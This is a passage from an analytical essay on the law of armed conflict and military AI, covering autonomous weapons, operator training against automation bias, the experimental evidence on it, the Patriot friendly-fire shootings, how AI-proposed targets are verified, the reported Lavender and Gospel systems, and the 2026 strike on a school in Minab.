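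She also argues that with any weapon, a person may become protected after the attacker has fired. The legal test is what the attacker knew when firing. That test works for a bullet, which a soldier aims at a particular person and which arrives in about a second, but it works badly for a drone that may search for hours. The drone's user has no particular person in mind at activation and can easily foresee that some of the people it finds will already be wounded or surrendering.

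A harder objection for the ICRC is that existing weapons do not detect surrender either. Schmitt points out that human crews routinely attack targets beyond visual range without being able to tell what anyone there intends. An artillery crew shelling a trench 20 kilometres away cannot see a soldier inside raise both hands. If that attack is lawful, it is hard to explain why a short attack on the same trench by an autonomous weapon must always be unlawful.

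The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic situations in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations, and it asks for a new rule banning such use. It compares this with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which most states adopted after they found that restrictions had not protected civilians well enough. That treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine process select a person to kill, and its working paper for talks in August and September 2026 warned that police and security forces might adopt such weapons (ICRC, 2026). As an account of existing law, its argument is strongest against weapons that search for people over a wide area or a long time. The case for banning all weapons of this kind depends more on ethics and on the experience with mines, where a simple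 prohibition worked better than complicated conditions.

States have not agreed to a ban. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president again called for a treaty against anti-personnel and unpredictable autonomous weapons. On 21 November a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed one. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. For now, a commander who wants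 to use an autonomous weapon against people must apply the general rules and judge, before activating it, whether it could recognise a soldier who has stopped fighting.

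## What training do commanders and operators need?

Commanders and operators often have to apply what they know about a system quickly, while tired or in danger. Under Measure G of the Political Declaration, states should train them to understand a system, judge it in context and resist automation bias. Steene and Jenks add that this training can include the law of armed conflict.

Operators must be able to run the system, for example by setting its search area, reading its display and switching it off. They must also be able to notice when its answer may be wrong and know what to check. Both operators and commanders must be able to apply IHL while they use it. A crew can be good at one of these and bad at another. An operator who processes forty proposals an hour without an input error may never have rejected one. Another may spot every doubtful label but not know that the law presumes a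 person to be a civilian when their status is in doubt. The military AI bills that US senators introduced in 2026 mostly concern technical proficiency, and Just Security points out that they do not describe how training should deal with automation bias.

### How armies build skill and discipline

In *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of “responsibility” in responsible command*, Corn (2014) describes how soldiers learn individual skills, practise them in small units, and then combine them in large simulated battles until their responses become almost instinctive. Corn, a law professor and former senior law of war adviser to the US Army, argues that soldiers must learn IHL in the same way. Lectures and threats of prosecution have little effect on a soldier under fire, who may care more about the next minute than about a future trial. If every exercise includes legal decisions, soldiers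 learn to comply with the law as part of the task.

West applies this sequence to AI. Operators might first practise on single images, then work through a list of proposals as a crew, and finally use the system in a full exercise with jamming, lost communications and civilians on the move.

Neither writer discusses the risk that training could reinforce automation bias, in which people, as Steene and Jenks put it, "reflexively or thoughtlessly concur" with a machine. Corn wants the right responses to become instinctive, but a crew that spends its exercises approving good proposals may learn to approve by reflex. It would be better to drill a check, such as looking at the raw image before reading the label, or stopping whenever two sources disagree.

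Corn also thinks that discipline means more than obedience. Disciplined soldiers will risk death to carry out orders, but they are equally committed to the legal limits on their power. The Japanese troops who captured Nanking in 1937 obeyed orders and fought effectively, and Corn uses them to show why obedience is not enough. West concludes that disciplined soldiers will refuse an unlawful order to use an AI system, and will intervene if they believe a comrade's use of one may lead to a war crime. She wants units to report, investigate and routinely punish misuse of AI, including failures to follow IHL in training. Punishing operators who ignore the rules makes sense, but punishing those who try to follow them and miss an error in an exercise would probably teach operators to hide their mistakes.

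### What automation bias is

Researchers distinguish two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a bus that the software has mislabelled as a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for instance by overlooking a crowd near the target plainly visible on the video feed. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than they are. The crew of the *Vincennes* made a similar error when they disregarded correct information from the ship's computers.

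People can become more prone to automation bias as software improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently highly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a hundred correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. An armed force therefore can't assume it will need less training against automation bias as its systems improve.

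### What the experiments found

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports on a simulated drone mission with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

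When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. A human appearance mattered little, since people changed their answer in 65.1% of cases even when the disagreement came from a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

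The participants were civilians, the researchers deliberately made them unsure of their memory, and they never learned whether an answer was right. An operator can usually look at the image again. The experiment therefore shows how readily people defer when they cannot check, but it gives little evidence of how often a trained crew with good imagery would defer.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. Over-reliance on the AI followed a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If soldiers respond similarly, a one-hour introduction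 to AI could do more harm than good.

Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in about 8% of cases and the civilians in about 18%.

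Cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, but the figures are probably too high. The design would produce roughly 520 easier trials with AI advice among the cadets, and the researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI confirmed an answer that was already right, where keeping the answer was not a rejection of advice.

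The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not prove their training was the cause. They did not randomly assign people to West Point, and they surveyed the civilians three years before the cadets. The cadets were also better at the task before receiving any advice, answering 77% of practice questions correctly against 52% for the civilians. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and for knowledge and experience of AI. But neither of those factors predicted who would follow wrong advice, which does not fit well with Steene and Jenks's view that understanding a system protects people from trusting it too much. The cadets also did the task as an online survey, in no danger, and the experiment could not detect errors of omission.

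Working with a machine for longer does not seem to make soldiers immune to its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a written dilemma about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The robot's advice had almost the same effect as the human's. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

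The result cannot show that the cadets trusted the robot too much. The dilemma had no correct answer, and the study had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they were asked again. The result is still a reason to combine training on the machine with training in the law, since an assistant that counts only total deaths does not account for the special protection that IHL gives civilians.

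Evidence about senior officers mostly concerns their opinions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, and remained under some human control and international oversight. These preferences are sensible, but an officer who holds them may still accept a wrong target from an AI system when busy.

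The best evidence on experienced professionals doing their own job comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a great deal, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that physicians in a randomised trial also followed wrong diagnostic advice from a large language model.

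None of these experiments tested a trained crew using a working military system. Combat could make the bias worse, because tired people under time pressure are less able to check. It could also make people more careful, since their own lives may depend on the answer. The experiments show that neither intelligence nor professional experience is enough to prevent over-reliance, so an armed force that believes its crews are not prone to it should test them.

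### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In Iraq, the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2017). Three aircrew died. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that a Patriot unit mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response. The Patriots appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign, so about two of every eleven things they shot down were friendly aircraft.

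A US Army briefing that July put part of the blame on training. For 12 years the army had trained the officers who controlled Patriot fire to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Ballistic missiles arrive fast and have nobody aboard, so a crew that trains mostly against them learns to react quickly but gets little practice in checking whether the object on the screen might be a friendly jet.

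The main official review, by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, focused more on the Patriot system itself. The board found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. It also blamed poorly performing identification equipment and the lack of a way to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

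Automation bias therefore only partly explains the shootings, because even a sceptical crew would have had little reliable information to check the computer against. The board wanted crews to have a greater part in choosing targets, but that would achieve little if they had lost the skills that the army's briefing described. The army was slow to fix this problem. In its report for fiscal year 2016, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, described tests of a later version of the Patriot in which training "remained inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements". It noted that tests of two earlier versions had found the same.

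### Which remedies work?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. The evidence for particular remedies is uneven, and almost none of it comes from armed forces.

Warnings are the easiest remedy, but they are not enough on their own. In the drone experiment, the robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, yet most changed their answer when it disagreed. Every participant heard the warning, so Holbrook and colleagues cannot tell whether it helped a little. A label reading "AI can make mistakes" on a targeting screen would still be a poor substitute for training.

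More specific information about reliability may work better, at least for people who have learned to use it. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested. The cadets switched their answers almost twice as often for the tested advisers (8.5% against 4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This comparison combined human and AI advisers and concerned an adviser's general record, so it does not show that a separate score beside every target would help. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that both simplistic and very demanding explanations make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

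Another remedy is to have operators decide before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing the AI's advice only on request. They cite Buçinca and colleagues, who used similar measures to reduce over-reliance among people planning healthy meals. However, participants in the drone experiment gave their own answer before hearing the robot's, and most still abandoned it when the two differed. Deciding first therefore does not solve the problem when people feel unsure of their answer. It may help more when they can check, as the cadets could.

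Deciding first also reveals disagreements between analyst and software. If an analyst records "civilian lorry" before the software shows "rocket launcher", the crew knows there is a conflict to resolve, and the unit can later count how often its analysts deferred to the software and check whether they were right to. The method fails when the person and the machine share the same mistaken assumption. Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of software that flags a disabled civilian as a threat because of an unusual walk. An operator who also finds the movement suspicious will see the output as confirmation. The essay concludes that making people engage critically with AI output may help but is unlikely to be sufficient.

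Exercises with planted errors have good indirect support. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people stay more alert when they have seen the machine fail. Ordinary exercises may not teach this, because a good system fails too rarely. If a program is right 99 times in 100, a trainee who reviews 50 proposals has about a 60% chance of meeting no error at all, so instructors have to plant errors. They should also include cases where the machine is right but looks wrong, since a crew that meets only planted errors may learn to reject good advice. Some of the planted errors should be missing alerts, because practising only on wrong labels doesn't train people to avoid errors of omission. No experiment cited here has tested whether such exercises still protect a crew months later, though armed forces could easily run one.

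The main evidence for keeping manual skills comes from the Patriot and the radiologists. An operator who can no longer recognise a vehicle without software has no independent basis for disagreeing with the software. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as well as the beginners, although the two groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. A unit can maintain these skills by regularly doing part of its work with the software switched off and scoring the results. This takes time, and commanders will be tempted to drop it when the software works well, which is also when the skills decline unnoticed. One of the 2026 Senate bills described in Just Security would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the skills its personnel retain.

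An armed force that can adopt only some of these measures should probably begin with planted errors and regular work without the software. Both give the crew direct practice in doubting a machine and produce scores that show a commander whether the crew can do it.

### May a commander rely on a certificate of training?

A commander with hundreds of operators cannot test each of them personally. Under Directive 3000.09, the heads of the armed services certify training for autonomous weapons. A commander may normally rely on that certification, or on a subordinate's report that a crew is qualified, just as commanders rely on a pilot's qualifications. Requiring more in every case would make it impossible to command a large force.

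A certificate is only evidence of proficiency, however, and it covers only what the operator was taught and tested on. If an operator qualified two years ago on an earlier version of the software, in a desert exercise, the certificate is weak evidence that they can use the current version in a city. A commander should therefore ask which version and setting the training covered, how recent it was, and whether the operator had to catch errors or merely complete the course. The commander should also take account of any sign that the certificate is wrong. If a crew approved most of the planted errors in last week's exercise, its commander can no longer reasonably rely on its certificate.

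West writes that if a commander lacks confidence that everyone involved will exercise appropriate care, the law prohibits using the system. This somewhat overstates the law. The rules on attacks depend on the expected effects and the feasible precautions, so a commander could lawfully use a poorly trained crew against a target far from any civilians. Her claim is much closer to the law when civilians are nearby and their main protection is the crew's judgment.

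Commanders also need their own training, even when the operator is certified. Measure G covers people who approve the use of a system as well as those who run it, and West asks whether the commander "reasonably understood how the weapon operates". A colonel who approves a strike because the operator is qualified, without knowing what the system tends to get wrong, lacks the understanding needed to judge the strike. The colonel should have taken part in exercises where the system failed and the commander had to decide whether to stop, but doesn't need to be able to work the controls.

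## How thoroughly must a target proposed by AI be checked?

The duty under IHL to do everything feasible to verify a target means that the check must suit the mistakes the system is likely to make, the harm a mistake would cause, and the time available. IHL sets no minimum number of minutes, reviewers or sources for the check. Someone who approves a proposal after only a glance has taken part in the decision but may not have verified the target.

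### From proposal to approval

Suppose software marks a walled yard at the edge of a town as a depot for rocket launchers. The operator who opens the proposal sees a location, a label, a score of 0.92 and yesterday's satellite image with a box drawn around a long vehicle. These details don't explain why the software applied that label. The operator also needs to know whether the label was based on the image alone or also on intercepted calls, phone movements or an old entry in a target database.

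*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), an article in the Israel Law Review, describes two ways a reviewer can catch a mistake. In a "plausibility test", the reviewer looks at some of the data the software used and asks whether its conclusion seems right. The reviewer can also look for evidence the software did not use. At the yard, studying the same image again is a plausibility test, while asking a drone crew to film the vehicle from the side adds new evidence. New evidence is usually more useful, because a crane under a tarpaulin that looked like a launcher to the software may also look like one to a person who sees the same picture.

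Whoever plans or decides on the attack must also confirm that the intelligence is current, since the law doesn't assign this job to a particular officer. They will normally rely on an intelligence analyst, who should give the date of every item in the file, not just the newest. The image may be from yesterday while the belief that the army owns the yard is ten years old. If a building firm has since bought the yard, the long vehicle is probably a crane.

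Planners next estimate civilian harm. They choose a weapon, work out the area where it could kill or injure people, and estimate how many civilians will be there at the planned hour. They then need to repeat the estimate for smaller weapons and other hours.

Finally, a person with the authority to order the strike approves it. This approval does not relieve the planners of their duty to verify the target. The commander can rely on the staff's work without repeating it, but should ask what evidence came from outside the software, when someone last confirmed how the yard is used, and who did so. If the staff cannot answer these questions, the target has not been verified. An approval form that names the person who made each check would make it harder for the operator and the commander to assume that the other is responsible for it.

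### The choices made before anyone reviews

Much of the decision has already been made by the time the yard appears on a screen. The joint targeting cycle is the procedure by which armed forces choose, approve and strike targets and assess the results. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) challenge the common view that AI software merely assists people in this process. Drawing on the reported Israeli use of AI since October 2023, they argue that software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally.

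If software scans 10,000 buildings and displays 100, an officer chooses among those 100 and never considers the rest. The order of the list affects which ones the officer examines before tiring. If the software also suggests a weapon for each, the officer may only check whether that weapon is acceptable, without considering alternatives. Lists compiled by human analysts also narrow the choice, but there are fewer of them, and an officer can ask the analyst what was left out.

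Wolf would address this concern by applying the duty to verify at every stage where a precaution could prevent a mistaken attack. He argues that if the duty covered only the decision that a target is a military objective, planners could carefully establish that a factory qualifies, then lawfully send aircraft so high that the crews cannot tell it from the civilian factories nearby. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for a different building, not because anyone thought embassies were lawful targets.

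The table lists Wolf's stages with an example of what can go wrong at each.

| Stage | What has to be decided | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which kinds of people and objects are lawful targets | Counting a ruling party's civil servants as fighters |
| Method | Whether to use software, analysts, troops on the spot or a combination | Using software that raises more false alarms than the available analysts |
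| Features | Which signs count as evidence | Treating a new phone as a sign of membership |
| Classification | Whether this person or object fits | Labelling a crane as a launcher |
| Identification and location | Whether the person or object found is the one on the list | Attacking whoever now carries the phone |

An operator who reviews proposals one at a time can catch some mistakes in the last two rows but hardly any in the first three. For example, if a headquarters has wrongly decided that civil servants are fighters, the operator will correctly confirm that each proposed target is a civil servant without catching the headquarters' mistake.

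Mistakes can also compound across the last two stages. Wolf points out that traditional targeting usually needs only one of them. A soldier who meets someone in enemy uniform has to classify that person but doesn't need a name. A team hunting a named general has to identify the general but already knows the general's status. Software that builds a list of suspected fighters from data and then searches for them has to do both. If 90% of the people on the list belong there, the search finds the right person 90% of the time, and the mistakes are unrelated, about 81% of the strikes will be aimed at correctly identified people who belong on the list.

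The choice of features deserves the closest scrutiny. Some features are facts that make something a target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. Others, which Wolf calls proxy features, only tend to go with those facts. A uniform is a good proxy in a war between regular armies. When fighters wear no uniform, software may combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's invented example, a person who shows all ten proxies has a 90% probability of being a fighter. If one is missing, the probability falls to 75% or 80%, depending on which one.

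Accuracy figures for targeting software hold only while the signs it relies on still distinguish fighters from civilians. Frequent changes of address may distinguish some fighters in peacetime, but civilians also move often when war drives them from their homes. Retraining the software on data from the current conflict, or at least retesting it, is therefore a precaution, but the operators who review its proposed targets cannot take it themselves.

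Someone also has to decide how many signs are enough to flag a person as a fighter. Wolf imagines a profile where 99% of the people who fit it completely are fighters, but only half of all fighters fit it completely. Accepting a looser fit would find more fighters but also flag more civilians. Wolf rightly leaves this choice to the commander, because it may affect how many civilians end up on the list more than any later review does.

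### How many mistakes does a review catch?

A commander can truthfully report that a human approved every target even if the reviewer caught few of the software's errors. In the earlier example of the town road, the software flagged 18 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones. A reviewer who catches 90% of the false flags leaves about 5 civilian vehicles on the list, while one who catches 30% leaves about 34. If neither rejects any military vehicles by mistake, nearly four-fifths of the first reviewer's approvals are correct, but only about a third of the second's.

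Even after the better reviewer has checked it, the town's list is much less accurate than the software's unreviewed output on the supply route, where 99% of flags were correct. To match that accuracy in the town, a reviewer could miss only about one false flag in 200.

A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 70% of false flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, the first leaves about 15 of the 49 and the second reduces those to about 4. If both look at the same blurred image and fail on the same vehicles, the second catches none of the 15 that the first missed. A second reviewer who sees the same screen and knows that a colleague has already approved the target is probably closer to the latter case.

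Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often the system's proposals are wrong, because without that figure nobody can judge whether a further check is worthwhile. He defines the "rate of false positives" as the share of civilians whom the system wrongly flags, but in his examples he uses it for the share of flags that are wrong. On the town road, the first is 5% and the second 73%. A commander who hears "5% false positives" and concludes that 95% of the proposals are sound would be badly mistaken, because only 27% are.

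The same article explains how the error rate affects which precautions are feasible. Suppose a precaution halves the number of mistakes but takes time. If two proposals in ten are wrong, it prevents ten mistakes in every hundred proposals. If one in a hundred is wrong, it prevents half a mistake, and the military disadvantage of the delay may outweigh the benefit. This reasoning is sensible for a short list, but a low error rate is a weak reason for a light check when the list is very long. A system that makes 20,000 proposals with a 1% error rate produces 200 mistakes, and halving them would spare 100 people or objects from mistaken attack.

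Commanders also need to know how many mistakes their reviewers catch. Armed forces can measure this by planting errors among the proposals, as in training. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Lewis as saying that a force which does not assess the effects of operations involving AI cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse. Similarly, a force that does not assess its reviewers cannot tell whether they make things better or worse.

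### What a casualty estimate leaves out

An estimate of expected deaths depends on every earlier step in the assessment, including the identification of the target. Suppose software estimates that a strike on a yard will kill two people in a neighbouring house. That estimate assumes the yard is a depot. If there is a 5% chance that it is now a school, and the strike would then also kill 100 children, the expected toll rises from two to seven.

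The expected toll of seven deaths is also misleading, because the strike will probably kill two people and may kill 102, but has no realistic chance of killing seven. A commander could not lawfully weigh the possibility that the building is a school against the value of destroying the launchers. As part of verification, the commander has to resolve doubt about what the building is before considering proportionality.

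Dorsey's warning that software may reduce the judgment on proportionality to a calculation applies even when the estimate of civilian deaths is accurate, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Software can display how many deaths a strike on a depot is expected to cause, but it can display how many deaths destroying the depot would justify only if someone has entered that number. Comparing the estimate with a casualty cutoff shows only who has to approve the strike, not whether the harm would be excessive.

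Human Rights Watch warns that such outputs can appear more certain than they are. It argues that if users cannot see how unreliable an inference is, they are making legal judgments about a picture of the battlefield that they cannot check. An estimate of three deaths could mean that planners counted three people in a guardhouse or that the software assumed average occupancy for a building of that size, and these call for different degrees of trust.

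Without a numerical estimate of collateral damage, a planner can hardly compare a strike at noon with one at midnight or justify calling the expected damage "low". A commander would be better served by a range than by a single figure, along with the software's assumptions about the building, the time of day and the people inside. The commander should also be able to state in words what the attack would achieve and why that justifies the harm.

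### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known allegations of cursory checks concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Lavender reportedly proposes people as targets, and the Gospel proposes buildings and other structures. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, based on unnamed Israeli sources. Wolf uses it as an illustration and says its factual basis is disputed.

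According to that report, Lavender analysed data on most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members, and the signs it used reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often. Anyone rated above a chosen threshold became a potential target.

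Human Rights Watch, which relies on the same reporting, says the system nominated tens of thousands of people as targets. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each, often only to confirm that the person was male, although they knew that some of the nominations were wrong (about 10%, according to +972). One officer reportedly described contributing only a rubber stamp.

Israel disputes this account. It argues, in Wolf's summary, that critics should look at the whole targeting process, in which its forces verify targets just as they would without the software. Both accounts could be partly true if a nomination was only the start of a longer process, or if practice differed between units or periods of the war. Outsiders can establish that Israel used software to process intelligence on targets, but without access to the strike records they cannot establish how carefully officers checked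 the results.

If the allegations are accurate, checking only that a target was male was almost worthless. The reasoning was that the armed groups had no known female operatives, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. A person's sex is new evidence in Wolf's sense only if the software had not already used it. The check removes women but no civilian men. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 nominations are wrong and 50 of those are women. Even if the officer catches every woman, 950 mistaken nominations remain. A simple rule in the software could have removed the women without an officer's review.

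A better check would not have been prohibitively slow either. Twenty reviewers dividing 10,000 nominations among them, and spending ten minutes on each, would finish in about 83 working hours, or roughly ten eight-hour shifts. That is a real delay, but a person suspected of long-standing membership in an armed group is seldom a target that will be lost within minutes. Ten minutes might still not be enough to verify someone's status from data alone, and an officer who remained in doubt would have to presume that the person was a civilian.

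Schmitt, who has opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, considered both systems in a June 2024 legal analysis. In a sentence that Wolf quotes, he wrote that an analyst "could perform the same task manually", though mostly not as quickly or comprehensively. This matters legally because no rule forbids a commander to receive a target proposal from a computer. The attacker must take the feasible steps to verify the proposal, and Israel's reply depends on its having done so. But speed and comprehensiveness matter too. Analysts could discuss each name when they produced 50 a year, but they cannot do that at 50 an hour.

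The magazine also described a system called Where's Daddy?, which reportedly alerted operators when a listed person arrived home, so that forces could attack there. To verify such a target, commanders mainly need to know how often the alert is wrong about who has arrived or where. Wolf observes that attacking people at home would also seem to maximise harm to others, which raises the separate duty to choose a time and place that spare civilians. An attacker who had verified the target perfectly would still fail in that duty if they could feasibly have struck the same person alone on the road.

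### Speed and scale in Iran

The American officials who spoke about the 2026 war with Iran were much more open about using AI. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. O'Connor reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, while a sworn Pentagon statement gives 2,000 in 96 hours. If the figures count the same things, the pace fell to about a third after the first day.

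A single team checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams sharing the work would have about 29 minutes. Neither figure is evidence of how long anyone actually spent, because planners may have reviewed many of the targets months before the war, different people carry out different checks at the same time, and one site may contain several targets. An investigator should therefore ask how many people reviewed the targets, when each target was approved, and what anyone rechecked before the strike.

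Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers had very little time to make sure that targets were legitimate, and predicted that this would lead to mistakes. He also warned that when software does so much of the combining of intelligence, a flaw in its design can have outsized effects. A flaw in shared software can repeat the same mistake across the whole list of targets, whereas careless analysts would probably each make different mistakes.

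Scale may also make later proposals worse. By July the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Once an attacker has struck the obvious military sites, a smaller share of the remaining places is likely to be military. Even if the system's error rates stay the same, a larger share of the places it proposes will be civilian, as happened when it moved from the supply route to the town. Reviewers who have approved good proposals for a month therefore need to become more suspicious as the obvious targets run out.

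### The school in Minab

The deadliest known mistake of the war happened on its first day, when a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults.

The available evidence strongly suggests that the United States struck the school, although President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had done it. The open-source investigators Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks, as ProPublica reports. Within two weeks of the strike, US military investigators had reached the preliminary conclusion that American forces were responsible, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

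The cause seems to have been outdated American records, which listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. Satellite images examined by The Washington Post show that the site had gained separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and wrote a note, but nobody saw it because the computer systems were not connected. The New York Times (2026) adds that Iran's navy had historically not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may help explain why nobody corrected the records.

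In May an American commander called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters. Experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer said that being beside or even inside a military compound does not make a school a lawful target. The school's location would matter if the missile had been meant for something else nearby, but a United Nations fact-finding mission rejected that explanation in September and concluded that the United States had deliberately aimed at the building, according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*.

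American forces could have aimed at the building deliberately without knowing that it was a school. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its investigators said American forces had acted recklessly. Both findings are consistent with the forces choosing to strike the building without making sure what it was. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require.

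AI's part in the Minab strike is still disputed. O'Connor describes media reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and calls the early speculation about AI wrong. The New York Times reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI was at fault. It also reported that Claude, a language model that works with Maven, helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on an aid worker's family in 2021.

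Whether an analyst or a program put the building on the list is disputed, but either way someone had to confirm before the strike that it was still a naval facility. Human Rights Watch concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the reported facts strongly support that conclusion. The building could not move, the change had been visible from space for about ten years, and the United States chose when to start the war. Comparing the label with a recent image would have taken minutes. Software could have run the same comparison across the entire list, which weakens any defence that planners had thousands of sites to check.

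Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing tasks can make such errors faster. A tool that flagged every target whose label was older than the latest visible change to the building would address the failure reported at Minab.

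The Pentagon had not released the official findings by 26 November. Egypt Independent reports that they went to the US command for the Middle East in April, and that an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded their release on 13 July.

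### Can speed excuse a skipped check?

Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure" that it uses to excuse skipped precautions. It accepts that operational constraints affect what is feasible, but does not count a shortage of time that the force caused by choosing a faster, AI-enabled method.

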